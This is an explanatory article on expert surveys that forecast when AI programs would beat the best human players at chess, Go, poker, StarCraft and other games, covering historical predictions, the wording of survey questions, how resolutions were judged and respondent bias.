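# Expert surveys on when AI will beat the best human players at games

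## Why experts are asked when machines will win at games

In expert surveys on machine game-playing, researchers ask specialists when a computer program will beat the best human players at a game such as chess, Go or poker. The specialists include people who write such programs, strong players of the game and, in more recent surveys, academics who work on machine learning in general. Respondents are the people who answer, and a milestone is the achievement they are asked about. The resolution is the later judgement of whether and when the milestone was reached as worded. The first such surveys, in the 1980s, were about chess. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its colleagues have included game milestones in their Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to machine-learning researchers.

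Games are better suited than most other tasks to forecasts of when machines will succeed. The rules of chess hardly change between generations, so a forecast from the 1950s and a match in the 1990s concern the same task. A title or ranking list identifies the best human, and a match between that person and a program ends in a score that anyone can compare with the forecast.

Chess also has ratings, which are calculated from a player's results against other rated players and put humans and programs on one scale. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history of computer chess, labels each period with a rating: 1600 for 1957–1969, 2000 for 1970–1978, 2500 for 1984–1989 and 2750 for 1996–1997. Regular tournaments supplied the results. According to ChessBase, the organisers of the United States Computer Chess Championship, which began in 1970, intended it partly as a benchmark of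 progress. Few other human skills have left a record that a forecaster could extrapolate.

### Forecasts by single people

Individuals made predictions before anyone polled a group. The best known came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research. Simon presented their predictions on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and the speech appeared in print the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or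 of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four predictions. The evidence for the chess prediction was thin, as Simon half admitted when he said that one existing program played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several others could handle the rudiments of chess.

When the ten years ended in 1967, no computer was close to becoming chess champion. Sullivan (1997) reviewed the predictions in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a few months after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. He could easily say that the chess prediction had come true 39 years after publication instead of ten, though no major chess organisation had recognised the match as a world championship. He had no candidate for the music prediction, and he found the psychology prediction hard to assess because the field is diverse and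 the prediction referred to "most theories". The same men made all four predictions on the same evening, and the one about a game was much the easiest to check.

The next famous forecast was a bet. In August 1968 David Levy, then Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half the bet (Levy and Newborn, *The Levy Bet*, 1982). Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he was earning £895 a year at the time. At a later workshop Seymour Papert, another prominent AI researcher, said he would bet on five years. Levy thought this was unfair to Papert, so he bet him £250 on the original deadline instead.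 Further bets, including another £250 with Michie in about 1974, brought the total to £1,250.

Levy's own view had hardened by then. In 1973 he wrote that he was tempted to speculate that no program would earn the title of International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the turn of the century. He added that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book".

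Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½. He lost one game, in which he had deliberately chosen a risky opening, and judged the program to be at least 200 rating points weaker than himself. McCarthy sent his cheque with a letter saying that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, but all the real progress had come from programs that searched huge numbers of positions by brute force. Levy had been right about the ten years but badly wrong about the rest of the century, and by 1979 he had changed his mind about the long run. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints an interview from that year in which he said that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer champion nonsense, but that he was now sure of it "in due course", though he did not say when. At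 the end of 1989 Deep Thought, a Carnegie Mellon University machine and the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0, as he had predicted.

Hans Berliner was unusually well qualified to predict when machines would win at games. He was a former world correspondence chess champion, and his backgammon program beat the reigning world champion in 1979. He also led the work on Hitech, which in 1988 became the first chess machine to beat a grandmaster, according to Spice in *Hans Berliner Was a Pioneer in Computer Chess*. On 18 March 1989, the chess columnist Keene reported in *Computer slayer* that Berliner expected computers to outplay the human world champion within four years. Three weeks earlier, Rocks had reported the figure as three years in *'Deep Thought' in chess*. The forecast pointed to 1992 or 1993, but Kasparov lost his match to a computer in 1997.

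A miss of four or five years is small compared with Simon and Newell's. But Berliner had been too optimistic before. In November 1985 he expected Hitech to be among the top 50 players in the United States by the end of 1986, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess*. By 1987 it ranked 190th, according to Spice. He was more accurate about the direction of progress than some very strong players. The former world champion Mikhail Tal held that no computer would ever threaten Kasparov, because chess takes imagination and computers have none. Berliner replied that "ever is far too long a time", as quoted in TIME's *In Chicago playing Hitech computer chess*.

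### Why one voice tells little

Someone who read Berliner's forecast in 1989 could not tell whether other specialists shared it. Press reports did not help much, since columnists tend to quote whoever has something striking to say. A few months later, COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quoted Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, as also expecting a computer champion within four years. Two similar quotations might reflect a consensus or just two optimists. Rocks thought that the programmers' predictions had so far been wildly optimistic, and that every chess writer who had said "never" had been wrong too. The builders had a machine to promote, while the players had a reputation to protect and many of them had not looked closely at a program since the days when programs were weak.

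Data on chess programs' past progress did not settle when they would beat the best human players. In Müller and Schaeffer's book, Murray Campbell, one of the makers of Deep Blue, recalls that people expected the graph of program ratings over time to flatten at about 2200, the level of a master. When programs passed that mark, people moved the expected plateau to 2400, and then to 2500. According to *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), a newsgroup thread to which Phelps contributed, Levy used the same kind of graph in 1986. He extended the ratings from 1967 to 1985 in a line and arrived at 1994 for world-champion strength. The thread also says that 43 computer scientists and strong players each gave an estimate at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship. Their answers ranged from 1994 to "never", and Levy's was 2014, twenty years later than the date he had extrapolated in 1986.

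One forecaster makes one or two such predictions in a career, so a correct one could be luck. Asking a group shows how much experts disagree, and combining their answers partly cancels errors in opposite directions, though not an error that most of the group shares. A group may also fail to agree. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel of experts at the ACM's 1984 conference could not settle whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player. A poll avoids that impasse because it needs only an answer from each person.

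### When machines passed the best players

Machines have since won, or come close to winning, most of the games about which researchers asked. These are the usual dates.

| Game | Year | Match or system |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook, from the University of Alberta, took the man–machine title when the champion Marion Tinsley withdrew, ill, after six draws |
| Chess | 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
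| Go | 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading professionals, 4–1; in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then first in the rankings |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 2017 | Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, holder of the Meijin title, 2–0 |
| Poker (no-limit Texas hold 'em) | 2017 | Libratus beat four specialists in the two-player game; Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019 |
| StarCraft II | 2018, professional level only | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 |

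Several of these years are open to argument, because winning a match is not the same as being the stronger player. Müller credits his co-author Schaeffer, who led the Chinook team, with a win over the human world champion, Tinsley, in 1994, although no program beat Tinsley over the board in that match. In chess, Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, writes in the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that Kasparov was still much the stronger player in 1997 but lost his nerve. Kramnik drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost one in 2006. He thinks humans had no chance left by about 2010, some thirteen years after the date in the table.

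In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) favors 2017 as the year AI surpassed the best human Go players. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie in May 2017 do not prove that it was the better player, but a new version that October could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100 (odds of about 8 to 1). If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie (odds of about 1 to 8), the October version would have won more than half, assuming that such odds multiply from one pairing to the next, as they do in common rating systems. Since the May version had won its match against him, a true winning rate below 11% is hard to believe.

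StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, is the weakest entry. MaNa seems to have placed 13th in the 2018 world championship circuit, so Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, concludes only that AlphaStar had reached a broadly high professional level. Even that depends on the rules of play, because a program compares better with human players if it is allowed to issue commands faster than any human could.

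In poker and backgammon, chance also makes it harder to judge who is better. The weaker side can win a short contest with good cards or dice, so Berliner's 1979 backgammon result provides less evidence of relative skill than a chess match of the same length would. The organisers of the Libratus match dealt with this by having the professionals play 120,000 hands.

### Five answers and what to do with them

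Researchers need ways to describe the list of years they collect. Suppose five respondents predict the year a program will beat the champion at some new game, and they say 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2083.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which is 2044. The median is the middle answer when all five are in order, which is 2035. The nine-year gap comes almost entirely from the last respondent, whose answer of 2083 is an outlier, meaning it is far from most of the others. If that person had answered 2183, the mean would have risen to 2064 and the median would have stayed at 2035.

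The interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers, leaving out the earliest quarter and the latest quarter. For these five answers, it runs from 2032 to 2040, though statisticians have several rules for placing the quarters in a short list, and the results differ slightly. A narrow range means that the central respondents roughly agree, even if the others do not.

A single year also does not show how sure each respondent is. One who says 2035 might be nearly certain or might be guessing. Some surveys therefore ask for probabilities, which form a cumulative curve showing the chance that the milestone will have been reached by each year. A respondent might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. The curve can never fall, because a milestone cannot be undone, but it may level off below 100% if the respondent thinks the milestone may never be reached. Counting the five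 single answers gives a similar stepped curve, with 20% of them falling by 2030, 40% by 2032 and 60% by 2035. Those percentages are shares of people, and perhaps nobody in the group believes that the chance by 2032 is 40%.

Researchers running a survey word the milestone, choose the respondents, collect the answers and combine them, and each choice can shift the result by years. In the 1993 newsgroup thread, one reader expected a program to beat the world champion in a single game in 1996, but in a match only in 2020. Respondents like Berliner would have given earlier dates for chess than respondents like Tal. Asking respondents for a probability curve gets more information from them than asking for a single year. Researchers can report the five answers above as 2035 or 2044, depending on how they combine them.

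## What "world-champion level" means in a survey question

A 1989 survey asked 43 computer scientists and strong players to name the year in which a chess program "will be able to defeat the human World Champion". In March 1993 Jay Whitley copied the question from the book that reported the survey and posted it to the newsgroup rec.games.chess. The readers who replied were forecasting different events.

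### One game, a match or the title

The reader who answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match first asked what "defeat" meant. Another reader, Roy Eassa, answered 1993 for a game and 2003 for a match. Both had good reason to separate the two, because a clearly weaker player can win a single game. Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist who had answered the 1989 survey, thought Kasparov was at most 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs. He supposed several of them would probably win at least one game in a 20-game match.

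The usual rating formula supports him. A player rated 200 points below the opponent scores about 0.24 points a game on average. If we assume for simplicity that there are no draws, 0.24 is the chance of winning each game. The chance of at least one win in 20 games is then 1 − 0.76²⁰, or more than 99%, and the chance of winning 11 or more, and so the match, is about 0.3%. On Hyatt's estimate, the best programs of 1993 were already likely to take a game from Kasparov if he played them often enough, and almost certain to lose a long match. Another reader, Abhay Thorat, declined to give a date for a single win because he thought it would come from a blunder, and nobody can predict when one will happen. For a series, he gave 2008.

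Whitley took the question to mean a match that would make the computer world champion and give it the higher rating. But a computer could be the stronger player without holding the title. Phelps expected a computer to play at world-champion level by early 1994 but doubted that one would ever be the official champion, because the international chess federation, FIDE, did not allow computers to hold its titles. Hyatt said that the 1989 question avoided the words "become the world champion" because FIDE would not have sanctioned a match for the title. He pointed to checkers, where Tinsley had to break with the game's federations to play Chinook. Simon and Newell had allowed for such a ban in their 1957 prediction.

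A forecast can also depend on whether the champion would agree to play. Paul Rubin answered 1996 for a single game but "never" for a match. He asked why a reigning champion would agree to a match once a program had won a game and the machines were plainly getting stronger. Thorat replied that the champion would do it for a lot of money. Rubin's "never" seems to imply that computers will always be inferior, but he thought the opposite. Strictly, his objection does not apply to the question as worded, because a program can be *able* to defeat a champion who refuses to play.

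A bet described in the thread avoids the problem. In 1985 Steven Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach a United States rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and he won when Berliner's Hitech did so about a year early. He then bet double or nothing that a program would attain world-champion status by the end of 1995, "either by rating or by defeating the human champion in a match". A rating comes from games against many opponents, so no single person can prevent a program from earning one.

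Nobody in 1989 had specified the hardware. One reader of the newsgroup imagined a commercial program on a fast home computer beating Kasparov. Richard Title calculated that this machine would be about four times as fast as current ones, too little to search even one ply (a move by one side) deeper. He valued a ply at about 200 rating points, so a program rated 2400 would reach 2600 at best. He was more hopeful about a parallel computer with 1,000 processors. A respondent who pictures a supercomputer should give an earlier year than one who pictures a desktop machine, even if they otherwise agree.

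Hyatt took the 1989 question to mean a match. If some of the other 42 respondents had a single game or an official title in mind, part of the spread in answers arose because they interpreted the question differently.

### The game milestones in ESPAI

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI, 2016) has longer questions. It covers 32 narrow tasks, of which each respondent saw four at random. The five game milestones that come closest to "beat the best humans" are below, with the explanatory notes that respondents saw.

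| Game | Wording | Note to respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Go | "Defeat the best Go players" while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played" | AlphaGo has probably played a hundred million games against itself, Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life |
| StarCraft II | Win against the top human players "at least 50% of the time", with "a video of the screen" as the program's input | Play is continuous, the range of actions is huge, the enemy is partly hidden and strategy is long-term |
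| Poker | "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | None |
| Atari | "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | Some of the games, such as Frostbite, require planning and had given trouble to deep Q-networks, an earlier type of game-playing program |
| Angry Birds | "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | This is the goal of an annual competition for AI programs |

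The standard of play differs between milestones. One Atari milestone requires the program to beat professional game testers, who are not necessarily the best players. Two others, for quickly learning Atari games and unfamiliar computer games, only require it to match or beat novices.

In the StarCraft question, "a video of the screen" excludes programs that read the positions of units directly from the game's software. The question does not limit how fast a program may issue commands. Readers of the published results can easily miss the screen condition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) cuts off the description of the milestone after "at least 50", probably because an unescaped percent sign in the LaTeX typesetting code hides the rest of the line.

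The poker question's phrase "well enough to win" sets no clear level of skill, because even the strongest player will probably lose a tournament with thousands of entrants. In practice this caused little trouble. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the survey's accuracy, that three judges agreed Pluribus had met the milestone in 2019 by beating professionals who included a World Series champion. They accepted this evidence of strength in place of a win in the event named in the question.

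### What counts as feasible

Respondents forecast when it would be feasible for AI to do each task, not when AI would do it. AI Impacts told them to count a task as feasible if one of the "best resourced" laboratories could carry it out "in less than a year", whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

This rule has the advantage of letting respondents ignore whether a company would spend a year of its engineers' time on Angry Birds. That depends on the company's budget and its managers' tastes, and a machine-learning researcher knows little about either. In the same way, "able to defeat" should have let Rubin ignore the champion's reluctance.

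It can be hard to tell when a milestone defined by feasibility has been reached. If a leading laboratory could, from 2020 on, have built an unbeatable Angry Birds program within a year but never tried, the milestone was feasible in 2020. No outsider could establish this without a public success to prove it, and the absence of one proves very little. Even when a laboratory does try, a task that becomes feasible in June 2020 may not be demonstrated until the spring of 2021.

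Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, needed a version of the rule he could check. He was writing six and a half years after the survey, and anything feasible a year earlier could have been finished by then. He therefore tested the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, counting only results that laboratories had disclosed. He says this probably undercounts, since laboratories may not disclose every success, and that his verdicts were somewhat subjective. He counted 10 of the 32 milestones as met, but even in hindsight his 90% confidence interval ran from 7 to 15. He thinks questions about what has happened would be easier to score than questions about what is feasible.

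Respondents also probably don't all apply such a rule. The survey's questions about automating every human occupation include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Even after testing these questions on people, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) still thought some respondents might have had adoption in mind (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

### The 2022 and 2023 editions

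AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 and kept the definition of "feasible". Alexander writes that the 2022 edition used the same wording as the first. Grace and colleagues report more precisely that the 32 task descriptions received minor edits between 2016 and 2022, to keep them accurate, and none between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also lists changes to the order and flow of the questions.

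The researchers kept every old task, including those they might have judged already achieved. This makes the editions comparable but changes what some of the questions measure. Respondents in 2022 could correctly answer zero when asked how many years it would be until a machine could play poker at World Series level, and a few did. Others may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so interpreted the task as something harder. Alexander doubts that this explains much, because the same respondents also gave dates years away for tasks that ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed.

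In 2023 the researchers added seven tasks, none of them a game, including wiring a new house and building a website that can take payments. All seven descriptions rule out further human input once the system has its instructions. Two also refer to an outside standard, one to a benchmark chosen in advance and the other to the rules of an existing challenge for replicating research. The older game milestones don't set conditions this definite, so a judge would have to decide whether engineers may adjust a Go program between games.

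### The Atari milestone, clause by clause

In early 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the "human baseline" on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark. Katja Grace, who led the survey, considered in *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) whether this resolved her own question. It was not obvious to her whether the result met the question's terms about testers, knowledge and "all" games, or whether anything else was wrong with it.

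The phrase "professional game testers" can be read in two ways. For at least 49 of the 57 games, the baseline came from a professional tester. For the other eight, Grace could not tell exactly what the comparison was, and assumed a similar standard. The tester had about two hours' practice on each game, played with the sound off, could not pause or reload, and received the average score of around 20 attempts of at most five minutes. When Grace searched online for high scores in a few of the games, she found better ones. One judge could say that Agent57 meets the wording because it beat a professional tester, while another could say that the words naturally mean a professional playing at full strength, and that two hours of practice without sound is not enough to reach that level.

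"No game-specific knowledge" could mean that the programmers put in nothing about any particular game or, much more strictly, that the program starts each game without having trained on it. Grace thought that Agent57 qualified under the likely meanings, but called the term somewhat ambiguous and asked for other people's views. The lenient reading is better because another ESPAI milestone requires a program to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of training play, also with no game-specific knowledge. That would be contradictory if training on a game counted as knowledge of it. However, a respondent who saw four of the 32 tasks would seldom have seen both milestones.

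"All Atari games" is the hardest clause to satisfy as written. In 2012, Wikipedia listed 381 games for the Atari 2600, and Atari made other consoles. The benchmark's designers narrowed the list to 123 games that had their own Wikipedia page, offered a single-player mode, ran on their emulator and were not prototypes or adult-themed. They drew 50 of these at random and added five from their training set. Grace did not know where the benchmark's last two games came from.

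Taken literally, Agent57's results cover only 57 of the 381 games, or 15%, but its 50 successes on a random sample are considerable evidence about the rest. If five of the 123 games were beyond Agent57, a random draw of 50 would have only about a 7% chance of missing all five. This evidence is weaker than it would be for a new sample, because researchers had been building programs for these particular games for about eight years and might have found methods that suit them better than the others. Grace thought it unlikely that this would leave a gap of more than a year's work. That was enough for her purposes, because the feasibility rule requires only that a rich laboratory could get there within a year, even if the program has not played the remaining games.

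She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, and proposed waiting a few weeks in case somebody found a fault. Three years later Alexander listed the Atari milestone as unmet, but his table describes it as beating "the best human Atari players", a much higher standard than beating the testers in the original. He may have judged the original text and shortened it only for the table, but a reader of the essay would think experts had forecast the harder task.

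### Did the experts expect Go in 2027?

A shortened label also caused the best-known mistake about the survey. Some press accounts reported that experts surveyed in 2016 did not expect a machine to beat humans at Go until 2027. But the respondents filled in the survey between 3 May and 28 June, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016, as Science News' *Year in review* (2016) records. The note under the Go question mentioned both AlphaGo and Lee.

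The question was about beating the best players with a human's amount of practice. By the figures in the note, AlphaGo had played about 2,000 times as many games as Lee. The note implies that self-play games count towards the limit, but a judge would still have to decide whether to count the continuations that a program works through while choosing a move, or the games by other people that a human professional studies.

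The year 2027 is also wrong. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 17.6 years, or by about the start of 2034. The raw answers that AI Impacts published differ from this figure. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 8.5 years, or about the end of 2024. Those asked for the probability by a set date gave medians of 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty. The paper's abstract does mention 2027, but as the date for driving a truck.

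Journalists could have seen the training limit without finding the questionnaire, because the 2017 preprint by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues already labels the milestone "Go (same training as human)". ESPAI contains no forecast for Go without that limit, so AlphaGo's victories cannot show that the survey's respondents were too pessimistic.

### A checklist for a question that can be resolved

Each of these disputes arose because the question left something unspecified. Anyone who writes a question about machines and games, or reads a forecast based on one, can check these points.

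- Opponent: a named person, the holder of a title, or whoever leads a given ranking on the day. "The best human players" is workable in chess and Go, which have rankings. It is much vaguer for Angry Birds.
- Format: the number of games, the time limits and the treatment of draws. Short contests mislead. A StarCraft program that wins only 40% of its games in the long run will still win a best-of-five series about 32% of the time.
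- Hardware and information: any computer or a stated class of machine, the screen or the game's internal data, and a cap on the speed of commands if speed matters.
- Training: how many games or hours the program may use, whether self-play counts, and what its designers may build in or adjust between games.
- Judge: who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if the evidence covers 57 games and the question covers all of them.
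- Feasibility or public demonstration: if feasibility, a rule for inferring it from what laboratories publish, such as Levermore's extra year.

With this list, the question in the 1989 chess survey might have been: "In what year will a program first win a public match of at least six games at tournament speed against the player who then leads FIDE's rating list? Any hardware and training are allowed, and the arbiter's published score decides the result." Rubin could still have answered "never", since the question requires the top-rated player to agree to play. To learn when he expected machines to be stronger, the researchers would have had to ask about ratings, as Edwards did in his bet.

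## Who is asked, and who answers

People who agree on what a question means can still give very different dates. A programmer, a grandmaster and a machine-learning professor know different things about computer chess, and each may have reasons to hope that machines will win sooner or that they will win later. Researchers have also asked standing panels of experts and volunteers on forecasting websites about AI.

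### People who write the programs

The 43 respondents to the 1989 chess poll were at a tournament for chess programs, and some of them wrote such programs. People who write chess programs know things that outsiders can't easily see, such as how much the last increase in speed strengthened a program and which weaknesses nobody has been able to fix.

Such people may also be too hopeful. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of polls about human-level AI that now runs to 2023, gives two reasons. Those who expect a project to succeed are more likely to join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. These reasons are about researchers trying to build human-level AI, but they apply equally to chess programmers. They also make expertise and bias hard to separate, because the people closest to the work know the most about it and have the most invested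 in its success.

Computer scientists are not always optimistic, though. In 1972 Donald Michie, who had bet in 1968 that a chess program would beat Levy by 1978, asked 67 people working in or near AI when a computer would show intelligence at an adult human level. According to AI Impacts, fewer than a third expected this by 1992, almost a third chose 2022 and the rest expected it later. The median answer was 50 years away.

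### Professional players of the game

Top players know better than anyone what the best humans can do, though often much less about the programs.

In 1996 the editors of a shogi yearbook asked professional players when a computer would beat a professional. Yoshiharu Habu, then the dominant player, answered 2015. In an English account, the question was when a computer would beat Habu himself, which is a much higher standard than beating a professional. His answer, which is only one player's, falls between April 2013, when the program GPS Shogi beat Hiroyuki Miura, ranked 15th, and 2017, when Ponanza beat the Meijin.

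Professional players also have a living to protect. In September 2005 the shogi program Tacos played evenly with a professional until about move 80, then made mistakes and lost. The next month the Japan Shogi Association barred its professionals from playing computers without permission, citing their dignity and the commercial value of such matches. Kunio Yonenaga, the association's president, later explained that a professional's win is not news, "but when a pro loses, it turns into a big deal". By early 2011 the association had approved only two matches. The title-holder Akira Watanabe beat the program Bonanza in 2007, and Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's player, lost to the program Akara in 2010.

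The ban left few public games for comparing programs with professionals, so it probably made the players' own forecasts worse too. After his defeat, Miura apparently regretted not preparing earlier, which he would have done had he known how strong GPS Shogi was. He was one of the best players in Japan, and he misjudged a program that had won the computer championship the year before.

### Machine-learning researchers

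For ESPAI, AI Impacts invited everyone who had published at certain leading venues in the previous year, whether or not they had worked on games. The organisers therefore didn't have to rely on their own idea of who counts as an expert, and they knew how many people could have replied.

| Survey year | Authors invited | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML conferences, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
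| 2022 | NeurIPS (the renamed NIPS) and ICML, 2021 | about 4,400 | 740 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | about 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2016 figures come from Grace and colleagues, the 740 respondents for 2022 from Alexander, and the 2,778 for 2023 from Grace, Stewart and colleagues. The numbers of invitations for 2022 and 2023 are approximate because they are the number of respondents divided by the rounded response rate. AI Impacts lists only 461 people for 2022 and 1,714 for 2023, probably because it counted only those who answered its main question about human-level AI. A fourth edition, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had 1,580 respondents.

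The six venues in 2023 were NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. Some of these cover AI more broadly than NeurIPS and ICML do, so a change in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023 could come partly from the new respondents. The wider list also added more researchers from IJCAI, which hosts the Angry Birds competition mentioned in one of the milestone questions. In 2016 and 2022, invitations went to IJCAI authors only if they had also published at NeurIPS or ICML.

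Machine-learning researchers know which methods might win a game and how quickly those methods have been improving, but many know little about the game itself or have never thought much about forecasting. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when human-level AI would arrive; 33% answered "very little" or "a little", and 39% "a lot" or "a great deal". Alexander suspects that people without a firm view choose a date partly for how it sounds, because they want to appear supportive of the field without seeming to expect miracles. If so, wanting to look sensible may influence their answers more than wanting machines to win.

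Trying to stay closer to what researchers knew, Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half answered between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years, far longer than most experts say when asked for a date. The 2016 ESPAI included similar questions. AI Impacts says the answers did not, at a glance, imply such long times, but nobody had analysed them carefully.

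### How 352 respondents became 24 answers

Far fewer people forecast any one game than took the survey, because each respondent saw only four of the 32 milestones. Respondents gave three figures for each milestone, so covering all 32 would have meant giving 96, too many for a survey designed to take 12 minutes.

If all 352 respondents had answered about all four of their milestones, each milestone would have averaged 44 answers. The actual average was about 38, presumably because some people skipped questions or stopped early. Grace and colleagues report 42 answers for Go, 39 for Angry Birds, 38 for all Atari games, 37 for poker and 24 for StarCraft. The StarCraft forecast therefore comes from 7% of the respondents, or about 1.5% of the researchers invited.

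With so few respondents, the median depends heavily on chance. If the 24 StarCraft respondents were a random draw from all machine-learning researchers, and their answers were ordered from earliest to latest, there would be about a 98% chance that the median of the whole population lay between the 7th and 18th answers, which is roughly the interquartile range. With 352 answers, there would be a 95% chance that it lay between the 158th and 195th, which is only about the middle tenth. If the central StarCraft answers were spread over ten years, the median of the 24 could easily be several years away from the median of the whole field.

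The samples are even smaller for each form of the question, because some respondents gave years and others gave probabilities. If the two groups were equal in size, only about a dozen people answered the StarCraft question in each form.

The later editions should have more answers per game. If the researchers again gave each person four milestones, the 740 respondents in 2022 would have given at most 93 answers on each of the 32 milestones. For 2023, with 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks, the limit would be about 285 per task. That is a far better basis for a median than 24 answers, though it is only about a tenth of the total number of respondents.

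### The people who did not reply

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from the invited people who don't. Suppose, for example, that half of the 1,634 researchers invited in 2016 expected a program to win some game in five years and the other half in fifteen. The mean for everyone would be ten years. If 30% of the hopeful half replied, because they found the subject exciting, but only 13% of the others did, there would be 245 hopeful replies and 106 doubtful ones, close to the real total of 352. The mean of those replies would be eight years.

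Inviting ten times as many people would not reduce non-response bias if they replied at the same rates. There would be about 3,500 answers, but their mean would still be eight years. The 2023 edition therefore has much less random error than the 2016 edition but could have as much non-response bias, or more, because a smaller share of those invited took part.

To limit the problem, Grace and colleagues kept the survey short and confidential, paid people for completing it, and did not mention its subject in the invitation, so that researchers with strong opinions about AI would have no special reason to open it. Afterwards they looked up public information on the respondents and on a random sample of 399 people who had not replied.

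| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Studied as undergraduates in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| Studied as undergraduates in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Mean years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 |

The paper describes the differences between respondents and non-respondents as small. That is fair for region, where gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. But respondents had 39% fewer citations on average and were two and a half years less senior, and random sampling would very rarely produce a seniority gap that large (p = 0.00006). The proportion of women was also about half as high among respondents. The comparison covers 406 respondents rather than the 352 in the headline figure, perhaps because it included people who started the survey but didn't finish it.

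These gaps would distort the forecasts only if senior or much-cited researchers expected different dates. In the same survey, neither seniority nor citations clearly predicted when people expected human-level AI, so it was reasonable to rule out a large bias from the measured characteristics. Unmeasured characteristics could still have caused one. Public profiles don't show whether someone thinks AI is about to transform the world, which is the difference most likely to affect both the forecast and the decision to reply.

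### Region, seniority and field

Respondents' forecasts in 2016 differed most by region. Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they had been undergraduates and compared their forecasts for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents from Asia gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 30 years, while those from North America gave a 50% chance within 74 years. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

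Differences in age or career don't seem to explain the gap. The authors also fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's forecast, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question. The coefficient for North America was 1.05, so a North American's date was about e^1.05, or 2.9, times as far away as that of an otherwise similar Asian respondent. The factor for Europeans was 1.7. Many of the Asian respondents were working or studying outside Asia by then, so the difference doesn't simply reflect where people work.

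Grace and colleagues report that the regional difference ran in the same direction for every job they asked about, but they give no regional figures for games, and the samples are hardly large enough to support any. If the overall proportions held, about seven of the 24 StarCraft respondents would have come from Asia and six from North America. For Go, where a regional split might be most interesting because so many leading players are Asian, the numbers would be only about 13 and 11. One game could also have had more Asian respondents than another by chance, which would have made its forecast earlier.

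The best estimate was that respondents one standard deviation more senior gave dates 10% further away, but the uncertainty ranges from 15% nearer to 42% further. The survey therefore found no clear difference between junior and senior researchers, though this doesn't show that they agree.

Questions about human-level AI also allow comparisons by field. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts reports the results.

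| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees at a conference on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Attendees at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| Leading AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2040 | 2075 |
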